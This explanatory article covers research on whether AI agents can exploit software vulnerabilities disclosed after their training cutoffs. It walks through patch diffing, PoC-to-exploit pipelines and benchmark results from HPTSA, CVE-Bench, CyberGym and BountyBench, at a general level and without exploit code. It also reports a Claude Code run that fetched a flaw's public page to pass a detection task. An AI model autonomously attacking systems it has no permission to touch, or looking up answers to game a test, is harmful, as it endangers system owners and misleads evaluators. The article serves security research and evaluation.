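# Can AI agents exploit vulnerabilities disclosed after their training cutoff?

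## Disclosure, patches and training cutoffs

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner does not allow, such as hand over another user's files or run a stranger's commands. Vendors and researchers publish new vulnerabilities every day, usually with a fix, and attackers have long used these announcements to target systems whose owners have not yet installed the fix. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and act on the results, can do the same. A language model is trained on text collected up to some date, called its training cutoff, so that text cannot cover flaws that became public later. If agents can still exploit these flaws quickly, owners may have less time to install fixes than they are used to.

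How much time they have depends on when the count starts. CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon University's coordination centre for vulnerability reports, describes coordinated disclosure as "a process, not an event" in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*.

### The life of one vulnerability

In an invented example, websites use an open-source library called Larch to unpack the compressed files their visitors upload. Larch has a flaw that can make it write data beyond the memory it has reserved when it unpacks a malformed file. A hospital's patient website runs on a commercial product that contains Larch. The flaw is numbered CVE-1900-0417 here because the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), which govern the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, reserve numbers beginning with CVE-1900 for examples.

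| Date | Event | Who can now learn of the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 February | A researcher discovers the flaw | The researcher |
| 5 February | The researcher reports it privately | The maintainers of Larch |
| 20 February | The maintainers obtain a CVE number | Nobody new |
| 10 March | The maintainers put the fix into the public source code | Anyone who reads the change and sees its purpose |
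| 24 March | The maintainers release a patched version | Anyone who compares it with the old one |
| 26 March | The maintainers publish an advisory | Everyone |
| 27 March | The CVE record appears | Everyone, including automated scanners |
| 2 April | A stranger publishes a working exploit | Everyone, with instructions |
| 7 April | The product's vendor ships an update with the new Larch | |
| 20 April | The hospital installs the update | |

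The flaw is a zero-day until 5 February, because the maintainers do not know of it and so no fix exists. From 26 March it is an n-day (some papers say "one-day"), meaning that it is public but still present on every system without the fix. Neither term fits the weeks in between well. The maintainers know of the flaw from 5 February, and the fix is in a public repository from 10 March, perhaps under a dull title about checking a length, but users have had no notice that they will need to install it urgently.

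The private stage is meant to give the maintainers a head start. Willis (2025), writing for Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, describes a common policy in which the vendor has 90 days to fix a flaw before the team discloses it. If the fix comes in time, users have 30 days to install it. Under that policy, the maintainers of Larch would have until 6 May to fix the flaw.

The CVE Program does not allow a CVE record to be the first public disclosure of a flaw. It wants the record online within 24 hours of the disclosure, and within 72 at most. A CVE number can exist for weeks with no details behind it, a status listed as "reserved" in *Vulnerability Status*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The year in the number is only a rough guide to when the flaw was disclosed, because the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.1.0* allow it to be the year the number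 was reserved, the flaw was disclosed or the record was published.

Attackers don't need to wait for any of this paperwork. They can use patch diffing, which means comparing the software before and after a fix to learn what the flaw was. With Larch, a few new lines in one function check the size of a field before copying it, so a reader can infer that the old version did not. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* likens patch diffing to a game of spot the difference. It says the method suits AI systems because they mainly have to read two versions of the code and the maker's notes, while a search for an unknown flaw covers the whole program.

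An attacker who knows about the flaw still has to build an attack. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input that triggers the flaw, which here would be an archive that crashes Larch. An exploit uses the flaw to gain access or control, which here would mean making the hospital's server run commands the attacker chose. Some crashes never become exploits. Turning one into an exploit can take a lot of work, because the attacker must control what the faulty write does and get past the protections in modern systems.

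The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given system. For the hospital, it lasts 41 days from the fix's appearance in the source code, or 27 days from the release of the new Larch. The hospital's staff could have acted only in the last 13 days, because their vendor had no update to install until 7 April. Willis calls the delay between a supplier's fix and its arrival in other firms' products the "upstream patch gap", and argues that for the user a flaw is fixed only once the update is on the device. Projects that publish their source code also have a delay between the fix appearing in the code and its release. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, found a median delay of 19 days for the Firefox browser, and Firefox is fast by industry standards.

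Real cases are less orderly than Larch. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, fixed two critical flaws. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of them to 2024, when a developer noticed signs of the problem but saw no way to exploit it. A security firm, Calif, reported a working attack on 11 August 2026. The CVE numbers began to circulate online on 20 October. That evening, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), which draws on the Foundation's timeline, Calif mistakenly published a video of its proof-of-concept exploit. The next morning Chainguard, a company that distributes PHP, released the fixed software more than six hours before the agreed time, so attackers could start comparing the old and new versions while most users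 had no patch to install. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted exploit four days before the patches, so someone may have known about a flaw even before these leaks.

### Models, agents and contamination

A model's training cutoff is the date its developer gives as the end of its training data. CVE-1900-0417 is a post-cutoff vulnerability for a model with a cutoff of 31 January. Whether it is one for a model with a cutoff of 15 March is arguable, because the training data could include the code change of 10 March but not the advisory. Anyone who designs a test has to decide whether to use the date of the code change or the date of the advisory.

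A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it, called the harness, runs the commands it writes, returns the output and lets it continue towards a goal. The harness also determines which documents the agent sees, what it retains from earlier steps and how many attempts it gets. In the Firefox tests by Xiao and colleagues, the agent worked in an isolated Linux system with a command line and a text editor but no internet access. It got three tries at each flaw, with a limit of three million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per try. For their Microsoft Windows tests, they added a live machine with the vulnerable version, and scripts that ran the agent's code there and reported whether and how the system crashed.

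These choices affect the results. An agent that can see its failed attempts crash a real machine gets feedback that a model unable to test its code does not, and three attempts give more chances to succeed than one. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, so a pass@3 score is not directly comparable to a pass@1 score.

Contamination means that a test's answers, or material close to them, are in the model's training data or somewhere the model can look them up. A model trained in the summer may have the stranger's exploit for Larch in its training data, and an older model with a web browser could find it any time after 2 April. Testers can guard against memorized answers by using a flaw disclosed after the model's training cutoff, and against lookup by running the test on a closed network.

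The task materials can also contain the answer. When maintainers fix a flaw, they often add a regression test to check that it has not come back, and this test may include the input that triggers the flaw. Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the regression tests from the Firefox patches before handing them over, and withheld the advisory text and the original reporter's material.

### What an agent may start from

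Two tests of the same flaw can measure quite different abilities, depending on what the agent has at the start. It may have no information about the flaw, a short description, the patch, a proof of concept (PoC), or published exploit instructions.

An agent given only the vulnerable software has to search Larch for a weakness, understand it, trigger it and turn it into an exploit. For the agent, this is the same as hunting for a zero-day, even if the flaw has been public for months. The agent may also find a different flaw, which is a real finding but not the one being tested. Graders check for this by running the result on both the vulnerable and patched versions. Xiao and colleagues counted a Firefox proof of concept only if it crashed the vulnerable version and did not crash the patched one.

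A short description of a flaw narrows an agent's search for it. The CVE Program requires each record to name an affected product, give the type of flaw, and include some prose and a public link. Advisories may add more. The one for the PHP flaws, in the PHP team's *News Archive* (2026), lists the fixed versions and the server set-ups at highest risk, and explains in a sentence or two how each flaw arises. For Larch, the description might be only "versions before 4.2 write out of bounds when unpacking a malformed archive". The agent would then know what kind of mistake to look for and roughly where, but would still have to find the faulty function, reach it and exploit it. Descriptions can help a great deal. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 exploited most of a small set of flaws when given their descriptions and almost none without them.

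A patch shows where the vulnerability is. The agent must still work out the fault from the repair, find an input that reaches it, and build the PoC and the exploit. How hard that is depends on the form of the patch. For Firefox, Xiao and colleagues gave the agent the source code change, the component name, the severity rating and two builds of the software. Windows is closed-source, so the agent had to compare compiled programs, which lack most of the names and structure that help a human reader. It also had automatically reconstructed code, a list of changed functions and Microsoft's advisory. Like many tests, this one therefore combined a patch with a description.

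An agent given a PoC doesn't have to locate or trigger the flaw. If a human expert wrote the PoC, the test measures only the step from crash to control. Xiao and colleagues instead started their exploit trials from PoCs that the same model had produced in an earlier round. They added the two times together, so their figures cover the whole process from patch to exploit.

An agent has the least to do when exploit instructions have already been published. It must adapt them to the target's version and settings, run them, notice what fails and fix it. This tests the agent's ability to follow a procedure and correct errors more than its understanding of the flaw, and people with modest skills could already do much of it with other people's exploits. The published instructions may also not work. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop*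 (2026) reports that hundreds of proof-of-concept exploits that did not work appeared online after the PHP patches, and that the security community had to check each one.

This order runs from the least help to the most, which differs from the order of publication. The patch for Larch was public on 10 March, but the description was not public until 26 March. An agent that receives only the description therefore lacks a patch that any real attacker could have downloaded. Such a test helps show how much a model can do with little information, but it may understate what an attacker could do on the same day.

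### Two questions for the evidence

A model may exploit a flaw it has never seen by reasoning about it, or it may repeat an exploit it remembers or looks up. Reproducing a known exploit for an old flaw is little evidence that the model could exploit a new one that nobody has written up yet. Looking things up is a realistic part of an attack, since human attackers can search the web too. But an agent that relies on finding a finished exploit online can't attack until someone else has written one.

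Whether an agent's success in a test means defenders have less time depends on the material it starts from, its speed, and everything an attack requires besides the exploit. In the Larch case, the hospital was exposed to a public exploit for 18 days. An attacker whose agent could turn the code change of 10 March into an exploit within a day would have had 40 days, nearly two weeks of them before Larch had a release to install. An agent that needed the instructions of 2 April would have changed almost nothing. Xiao and colleagues list finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection as other parts of an attack, none of which their tests measured.

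Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) reports that attackers already have AI systems that scan software updates and build attacks from them without human involvement. In the case of the PHP flaws, Amazon recorded an attempt before the patches came out, and more followed within hours of the advisory. About three weeks later, however, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because the flaws were harder to exploit on live systems than in a demonstration. One consultant quoted in the article cautioned that earlier break-ins might still come to light.

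## 2024: GPT-4 and the first test on newer vulnerabilities

In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could exploit most of a small set of publicly disclosed flaws. Earlier work had mostly used practice websites and "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a player proves a break-in by finding a hidden string. This group used flaws in real software and counted how many were newer than the model's training data. Other researchers often skipped that check. In *AutoPentest*, Henke (2025) reviewed 14 AI systems for security testing and found that researchers had tested five of them on targets older than their models' training cutoffs, so the models may have seen published solutions.

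### The flaws and the agent

The team had to install each vulnerable program themselves, so they used only open-source software and dropped any flaw they could not reproduce. Fourteen of the 15 flaws came from the CVE catalogue. The other was ACIDRain, an attack from a 2017 academic paper that exploits the timing of simultaneous requests to a database. Most of the flaws were in web applications, and five of those were cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a page that other people will open. The others included a flaw in Astropy, a Python package for astronomy, that let an attacker run commands. Another was in runc, a program that runs software in isolated containers, and let an attacker break out of a container. Eight of the 15 flaws were rated high or critical in severity.

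The agent was simple, with 91 lines of code and a prompt of about 1,000 tokens that encouraged the model to be creative and not give up. GPT-4 ran in a ReAct loop, choosing an action, reading the result and then choosing the next action. It had a web browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a tool for running code, and it could retrieve the CVE description of the flaw. The team ran the attacks on isolated copies of the vulnerable software and judged by hand whether each one had worked.

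GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none of the vulnerabilities in the same framework. Fang and colleagues thought these models were much worse at using tools than GPT-4. ZAP and Metasploit, two programs that security testers use to look for known weaknesses, also scored zero, but that comparison is less informative because scanners can't use a prose description of a flaw, and the team could not run the two programs on several of the flaws at all.

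### Success in five attempts and in one

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once in five attempts (a pass@5 of 86.7%), but only 40% of its individual attempts succeeded.

The gap between these two figures depends on how evenly the successes are spread across the flaws. If every attempt independently had the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.4 and k = 5, this is 92%, a little above what the team observed. An agent that always exploits six of the flaws and never exploits the other nine also succeeds in 40% of its attempts, but its pass@5 is only 40%. GPT-4 was much closer to the first case. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once, but not reliably, succeeding in an average of 2.3 out of five attempts on those 13.

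In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a later paper from the same group, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) prefer pass@5 because an attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable as long as failed attempts do the attacker little harm. On a live system, a failed attempt can crash the target or alert its owner, and then the 40% matters more.

Each attempt cost an average of $3.52 in fees to OpenAI, nearly all of it for the web pages and terminal output the model read. Dividing by the 40% success rate gives $8.80 per exploit. Fang and colleagues compare this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. But the $8.80 figure counts repeated successes on the same flaw as separate exploits. All 75 attempts would have cost $264, or about $20 for each of the 13 flaws exploited. An attacker could spend less by stopping after the first success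 on each flaw. Neither the $8.80 nor the $20 includes the time people spent setting up the targets and checking the results.

### Newer flaws and older ones

Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after 6 November 2023, the date Fang and colleagues give as GPT-4's training cutoff. The agent exploited nine of these (82%) and all four of the older ones.

Both failures were therefore on newer flaws. The team's explanations don't involve the flaws' age, though the pattern might suggest that GPT-4 did better on flaws it remembered. One failure was on Iris, a web platform for people who respond to security incidents. Its navigation runs on JavaScript, and the agent kept trying to use forms and buttons before taking the steps that would make them available. The other was on Hertzbeat, where the team says language may have been a cause, because the detailed description was in Chinese and the prompt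 was in English.

The sample is also too small to settle the question. If two failures fall at random among 15 flaws, the chance that both land among the 11 newer ones is 11/15 × 10/14, or 52%. The result is therefore about what one would expect if age made no difference, but one might well see it if age made a moderate difference too, because four older flaws are too few for a comparison. Even if the agent had failed on seven of the 11 newer flaws and none of the older ones, chance alone would produce a split like that about 5% of the time. The test could have detected only a very large drop in success on newer flaws.

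The cutoff date is doubtful. OpenAI said its preview of GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, had knowledge of events up to April 2023. Crouse (2023), in *OpenAI DevDay*, dates that announcement to 6 November 2023. The team does not name the exact version it used, but it may have mistaken this model's release date for its training cutoff. If so, two WordPress flaws from July 2023 belong in the newer group.

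| Assumed cutoff | Older flaws exploited | Newer flaws exploited | Chance that two random failures are both on newer flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 November 2023 | 4 of 4 | 9 of 11 | 52% |
| April 2023 | 2 of 2 | 11 of 13 | 74% |

The correction slightly raises the number of successes on newer flaws and makes the comparison with older ones even weaker.

A more awkward problem is that the team dates each flaw by its CVE entry. Astropy's entry appeared on 18 March 2024, but its number begins with CVE-2023, so someone had reserved the number the year before. The fix may also have been in public code by then. This matters because the team uses Astropy as an example of GPT-4 writing a working exploit for a flaw outside its training data. Most of the other newer flaws have 2024 numbers, so their dates are less doubtful.

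The team do not report how long the attempts took, but the paper came out on 11 April 2024, 24 days after the Astropy entry, so the agent must have exploited that flaw within 24 days of the entry.

### Without the description

When the team withheld the CVE descriptions, GPT-4 had to find each flaw as well as exploit it, and its pass@5 fell from 86.7% to 7%, or one of the 15 flaws. Fang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them.

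Their other figures suggest that finding the flaw was not the only difficulty. Without the descriptions, the agent still identified the correct vulnerability in five of the 15 cases, but it exploited only one of those five. With the descriptions, it exploited 13 of the 15. The descriptions may also have helped with the exploit, for example by specifying the vulnerable page or input. Or the agent may have used up much of its limited context, the amount of text a model can consider at once, on the search. The team suspected a limit of this kind because the agent took about as many actions without the descriptions (21.3 on average) as with them (24.3), even though it had more to do.

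It also searched poorly for ways to attack. On one flaw, it listed several kinds of attack that might work but tried only variations of one.

The team reports that the agent found 55.6% of the vulnerabilities published after the cutoff, but this figure cannot be right. There were 11 such vulnerabilities, and the agent identified only five vulnerabilities in all, so it can have found at most 45.5% of the newer ones. The team may have divided five by nine, the number of newer vulnerabilities that the agent exploited with the descriptions, instead of by 11. If so, the agent identified five newer vulnerabilities and none of the four older ones. That would be mild evidence against it drawing on memory, though four vulnerabilities are very few.

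### Rohlf's reply

Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, disputed the paper in a reply titled *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He objected that the agent could find public exploits for these flaws with a web search, that many of the flaws were simple, and that the group had withheld its code and prompts.

The point about search is the most serious, because this agent could look up a flaw from March 2024 as easily as one from 2021. If it found finished exploits, its nine successes on newer flaws show only that it could adapt and run them.

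The paper does not rule this out. Fang and colleagues did not repeat the test with web search switched off, and they do not report what the agent searched for or read. Their argument that GPT-4 could exploit flaws outside its training data addresses the concern that it had memorized them, but not that it looked them up online.

Some of their results suggest that web search alone was not enough. The nine other models ran in the same framework and exploited nothing, although any public exploits were on the web for them too. One successful attack on a WordPress plugin took 100 steps, and the agent spent 70 of them navigating the site, which it would have had to do even with a copied exploit. But these results are also consistent with an agent that started from published exploits and adapted them better than the other models could. Later researchers avoided this ambiguity by blocking web access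 or choosing flaws that nobody had written up. For example, Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* reports that agents built exploits for a flaw in QuickJS, a JavaScript engine, when no public exploit for it existed.

Rohlf is largely right that the flaws were simple. A third of them were cross-site scripting, and none required the attacker to take control of a faulty memory write, as the invented Larch flaw would. The team also dropped flaws that were hard to set up, which probably favoured easy cases. The high severity ratings don't show that the flaws were hard to exploit, since they mainly reflect how much damage a flaw can do. The runc flaw, rated 8.6 out of 10, took the agent the fewest actions (10.6 on average), while a WordPress flaw rated 6.1 took the most (48.6). ACIDRain is the clearest exception to Rohlf's point, because the agent had to place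 a test order in an online shop, record the details and write a program that exploited the timing of the shop's database. The result therefore applies mainly to simple flaws, but it still matters because attackers use those too.

The team had a good reason to withhold the prompts. They had shown their findings to OpenAI before publication, and OpenAI asked them not to release the prompts publicly. They offered to share the prompts on request. Still, the missing details make the result hard to check, and the team had the same problem with another research group's work. That group's agent performed much worse, and the team says it cannot tell why because the group had not released the details. It guesses that the prompt made most of the difference. If a prompt can matter that much, outsiders can't judge the 86.7% without seeing it. A log of the agent's web searches, with the exploit details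 removed, would have helped answer the first objection without revealing the prompt.

However, Rohlf's title claims more than these objections support. They show that the paper did not prove GPT-4 could work out exploits for itself, which leaves open whether it could.

### HPTSA: a team of agents without descriptions

The Illinois group next tried to improve on the 7%. Zhu and colleagues thought that a single agent failed because its context filled up quickly and it had trouble switching from one kind of attack to another. In their system, HPTSA (short for "hierarchical planning and task-specific agents"), a planning agent explores the website and decides what to try. It passes its plan to a manager, which sends out specialist agents and uses their results to direct the next ones. Of the six specialists, four each handle one common type of web flaw, one uses the ZAP scanner, and one is a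 generalist. The specialists have guides and articles on their type of attack.

The team tested HPTSA on 14 web flaws published between 1 February and 24 May 2024, after first exploiting each one by hand. The dates are more convincing this time because the version of GPT-4 they used came out on 25 January 2024, so its training data could not include the CVE entries, whatever its exact cutoff. They also checked that the agents did not look up the flaws, through search engines or otherwise, so Rohlf's objection about search is much weaker here.

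HPTSA's pass@5 was 42%, or six of the 14 flaws, and 18% of its attempts succeeded. On the same flaws, the earlier single agent had half that pass@5 without descriptions, or about three flaws. With descriptions, it had up to 1.8 times HPTSA's pass@5, or about 11 flaws. Dividing the work among agents therefore roughly doubled the number of flaws exploited without descriptions, but giving the single agent descriptions helped more.

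Without descriptions, the single agent also scored higher than in the first test, at about 21% compared with 7%. With sets this small, the choice of vulnerabilities can change a score a lot.

Four flaws appear in both tests, and the results on one of them show how a description can help. The flaw, in the ticket reservation system alf.io, involves a server address that does not appear on the website. GPT-4 exploited it in the first test, where it was given the CVE description, but HPTSA had no description and never found the address.

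Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of HPTSA to see which mattered. Replacing the specialists with a single general agent halved pass@5, and removing the documents lowered it by a fifth. Pass@5 fell the most, to a sixth of the full system's (about one flaw in 14), when the team removed the planner and manager and chose specialists at random. This fits the weakness they had seen in the first agent, which had several attacks to draw on but switched between them poorly.

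In one recorded HPTSA attempt, on a content management system called flusity, the manager called three specialists and ran each of them three times. The cross-site scripting agent stopped early in its first run and exploited a real flaw in its second, but not the one the team was testing for. It found the right one in its third run. The agent for database attacks failed, but its runs helped the manager direct the next specialist to the administration pages, where that agent exploited a second flaw from the test set. One HPTSA "attempt" can contain nine runs by specialists, so its 18% success rate is not directly comparable with that of a single agent making one attempt. HPTSA cost $4.39 per attempt, or about $24 per success, compared with $3.52 per attempt in the first test.

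The paper's title calls the flaws zero-day vulnerabilities because the agents did not know of them, but they were not zero-days in the usual sense, since the flaws and most of their fixes were already public. Henke also calls the label questionable, writing that the prompts included the official CVE descriptions. The published paper contradicts this, since it says the single agent given those descriptions had strictly more information than HPTSA. The agents did get some help, because the team adjusted the prompts for each flaw to supply what an attack needed, such as a user account. On flusity, the agents used credentials they had been given to log in and then reached the administration pages, which would have been harder for a stranger on the internet.

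Many accounts of HPTSA give higher numbers than the published version because they follow the first version, from June 2024. IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024) quotes a pass@5 of 53% on 15 flaws, or eight successes. The published version has six successes on 14 flaws. Dropping one solved flaw would have left seven successes, so something else must also have changed between the versions.

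Daniel Kang, who co-wrote both papers, told IT Brew that leading AI companies were wrong to conclude that their models were no better than automatic scanning tools at finding vulnerabilities. In his group's test, ZAP and Metasploit found none of the flaws that HPTSA exploited. The result supports him for web flaws of this kind, though two open-source scanners are a weak baseline. He also said that defenders could use the same method for cheap security testing.

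AI models have long since surpassed GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues tested a later OpenAI model, o3, in HPTSA and got a pass@5 of 36%, exploiting one flaw fewer than with GPT-4. But in 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the documents without adapting them to the website, so the low score may reflect a poor fit with the harness more than a lack of skill. In *ExploitGym*, a later benchmark in which agents must turn vulnerabilities into working exploits, the strongest models were Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which succeeded on 157 and 120 tasks respectively with their safeguards switched off.

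## 2025: larger benchmarks of real vulnerabilities

The Illinois group's sets of 15 and 14 vulnerabilities were too small to show whether GPT-4 did worse on newer flaws. In 2025 several teams, including the Illinois group, published larger benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. They put each vulnerable program into containers, which are isolated copies that start in the same state every time. They also wrote programs called graders that check whether an attack has worked. Other researchers could then run new models on the same tasks.

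Building such a set takes a lot of human work. For *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) needed 5 to 24 hours per vulnerability to install the software and write an exploit that proved the flaw was real. Other teams avoided some of this work in ways that affected what their benchmarks measure.

### CVE-Bench: critical flaws in web applications

CVE-Bench, the Illinois group's benchmark, has 40 tasks. Each involves a flaw rated "critical" in severity in a free web application, such as a WordPress plugin or a tool for running AI models. The agent received the application's address and a list of eight goals, including logging in as the administrator, reading a secret database table and making the site stop responding. It succeeded if the grader found that it had achieved any one of them. The team ran every task with and without the NVD's short description of the flaw. *BountyBench*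 (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agents did not get the source code, although the projects were open source and a real attacker could have downloaded it.

The team tested three agent programs, all running GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than the one in the first test. One was HPTSA, their earlier system of specialist agents, with the addition of sqlmap, a standard tool that automates attacks on databases. The others were AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, and an agent from a benchmark of capture-the-flag puzzles. Given five attempts, the best agent succeeded on 13% of the tasks (about five flaws) without a description and 25% (about ten) with one.

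The 25% figure is doubtful because the paper's introduction gives HPTSA's best score with descriptions as 13%, although the results section and conclusion both give 25%. No other agent could have reached 25%, since AutoGPT did worse with descriptions than without them and the puzzle agent scored only 2.5%.

AutoGPT's odd result comes from the grading, which accepted any route to a goal. Without a description of the listed flaw, AutoGPT sometimes found an easier one. On a payroll system, for example, it got in through the login form, while the listed flaw was on another page. Such a route would serve an attacker equally well, but it does not show that the agent could exploit the newly disclosed flaw.

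All 40 flaws in Zhu and colleagues' set became public between 1 May and 14 June 2024, so for almost any model they fall on the same side of the training cutoff. The set is therefore poorly suited to comparing flaws from before and after a cutoff, and the main text does not make that comparison for GPT-4o. The team used a version of GPT-4o released in November 2024, after the flaws became public. Unlike in the HPTSA test, the release date therefore cannot rule out that the model's training data included information about the flaws.

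### CyberGym: reproducing crashes in open-source projects

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reached 1,507 tasks by using flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz had already documented. This automated service feeds random inputs to open-source programs until they crash. It saves the input that caused the crash and keeps checking whether the maintainers have fixed the flaw, so each flaw comes with a PoC and an identifiable patch. The tasks cover 188 projects and flaws disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025. Nearly all are memory errors, like the one in Larch.

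In the main version of the task, the agent received a short description of the flaw and the source code from before the fix, typically around 390,000 lines, and had to write an input that triggered the flaw. It could run each attempt on a copy of the program, read the output and try again. An attempt counted if it crashed the unpatched program but not the patched one. This check ties a success to a particular flaw more closely than CVE-Bench's grader does, but it requires only a PoC. The most common kind of crash, with 458 tasks, comes from reading past the end of a buffer, which may leak data but does not in itself let an attacker change anything.

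Wang and colleagues also varied how much the agent was told:

| Level | What the agent received |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The unpatched source code |
| 1 (main task) | The same, with a description of the flaw |
| 2 | The same, with a record of where the program crashed on the original PoC |
| 3 | The same, with the patch and the patched source code |

GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0, about 9% at level 1, and more at levels 2 and 3. The team presents level 3 as the situation of an attacker studying a patch, but it is a little generous because that attacker would not normally have the crash record. The descriptions are also more useful than many public ones. GPT-4.1 wrote them from the maintainers' notes on each fix, and the team used it to filter out notes that did not explain the flaw or give its location.

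Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on the full set, 17.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a random sample of 300 tasks when it could reason at length, but only 7.7% with minimal reasoning. The team broke down two agents' results by difficulty. Both agents did best when a few bytes were enough to cause the crash, and succeeded only about 10% of the time when the original PoC was longer than 100 bytes, as it was for two thirds of the tasks.

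The larger set allowed a better comparison of older and newer flaws than the 2024 tests had. Wang and colleagues split the tasks at each model's training cutoff and found no statistically significant difference in success rate between older and newer flaws for any of the four models with more than 50 newer ones. The fourth column of the table below shows how many newer flaws each model would have reproduced at its success rate on the older ones.

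| Model | Success on older flaws | Newer flaws tested | Expected successes | Actual successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 88 | 10.5 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 142 | 13.8 | 8 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% | 113 | 8.8 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% | 142 | 3.4 | 4 |

Three of the models did almost exactly as well on newer flaws as on older ones. GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the newer ones, though the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.13 in one of the team's two tests). The comparison would have revealed a model that depended mainly on memory, but it could miss a smaller effect. For example, if memory accounted for a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successes on older flaws, the model should have reproduced about seven of the newer ones, but it would still have reached 11 or more by chance about 9% of the time.

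The team also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 look for any flaw in the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes and GPT-4.1 caused 16. The researchers checked the crashes by hand and confirmed 25 different vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before, 22 of them found by GPT-5. This result is harder to explain by memory because there was no published account of these flaws, though the models may well have seen similar mistakes in other code. Here too the models only had to cause a crash, and people worked out which crashes mattered.

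### BountyBench: finding, exploiting and repairing

Many companies pay outsiders a bounty for reporting a vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 flaws that had earned bounties of $10 to $30,485. The flaws came from 25 open-source systems, and each was made into three tasks, for a total of 120. For each flaw, the researchers spent up to tens of hours installing the software, filling its databases, creating user accounts, and writing a working exploit and a patch, all by hand. The agents could run any command in an isolated Linux system and had up to three attempts at each task.

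| Task | What the agent received | What counted as success | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | The code, the running system and any logins it needed | An exploit that worked on the current version but failed on a patched one, or one that visibly damaged the system | 12.5% (o3 in OpenAI's Codex CLI) |
| Exploit | The same, with the full bounty report and a script that checks for success | An exploit that passed the check on the current version and failed it on the patched one | 67.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the team's own agent) |
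| Patch | The code, the running system and details of the flaw | A fix that stopped the team's exploit without breaking the software's tests | 90% (o3 and o4-mini in Codex CLI) |

One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for developers of AI applications, where any user could delete another customer's project because the code didn't check who owned it. To detect this flaw, an agent had to notice the missing check and then use one account to delete a project belonging to another. For the exploit task, the agent was given the bounty hunter's report, which includes steps for reproducing the flaw. The 67.5% therefore mostly measures how well an agent can turn published instructions, which are often incomplete, into a working program. CyberGym's agents started with much less information, so the gap between 67.5% and 17.9% is little evidence of which software is easier to attack.

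The 90% score for patching is encouraging for defenders, but the graders tested each fix against only one exploit, so others might still work. The exploit scores may understate what some agents can do, because o3 in Codex CLI refused 14.1% of the time on safety grounds.

Zhang and colleagues also found an agent looking up an answer. One version of the detection task included the title of the bounty report. For a flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, that title contained the CVE number. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used a tool for opening web pages to fetch curl's own page about the flaw, and the grader scored the run as a success. This was one of only three times that Claude Code used the tool, so it hardly affects the totals, but Rohlf suspected the same behaviour in the 2024 test.

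The flaws are fairly recent, with 85% disclosed in 2024 or 2025. The team charted each agent's success on flaws disclosed before and after its model's cutoff, but ran no statistical test and left out DeepSeek-R1 because its cutoff was not public. They report that $7,920 (82%) of the $9,700 that the agents would have earned for detection came from flaws disclosed after the cutoff, so the agents were not just finding flaws they had read about. But the $9,700 comes from only 13 successes, some of them different agents finding the same flaw, so a single large bounty can shift the share a lot.

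### CVE-GENIE: from a CVE record to a working test

If people need a day or more to prepare one vulnerability, benchmarks will always lag behind new disclosures. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tried using AI agents for the preparation too. Their system, CVE-GENIE, starts from a CVE number and collects the description, the patch and the advisory, including any PoC the advisory contains. Some agents install the vulnerable version, others write an exploit, and others write a program that checks whether the exploit works. A "critic" agent reviews the work at each stage.

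CVE-GENIE made up to three attempts to reproduce each of 841 vulnerabilities in software with public source code. It succeeded on 428 (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per vulnerability. If that average includes the failures, each success cost about $5.44. In earlier trials, a successful run took about 18 minutes.

All 841 flaws were published between June 2024 and May 2025, after the stated cutoff of the two OpenAI models used, o3 and o4-mini. There were no older flaws for comparison, but the result is the largest of 2025 on post-cutoff vulnerabilities. It suggests that a model can be useful on a flaw disclosed after its cutoff if it has access to what others have published about it.

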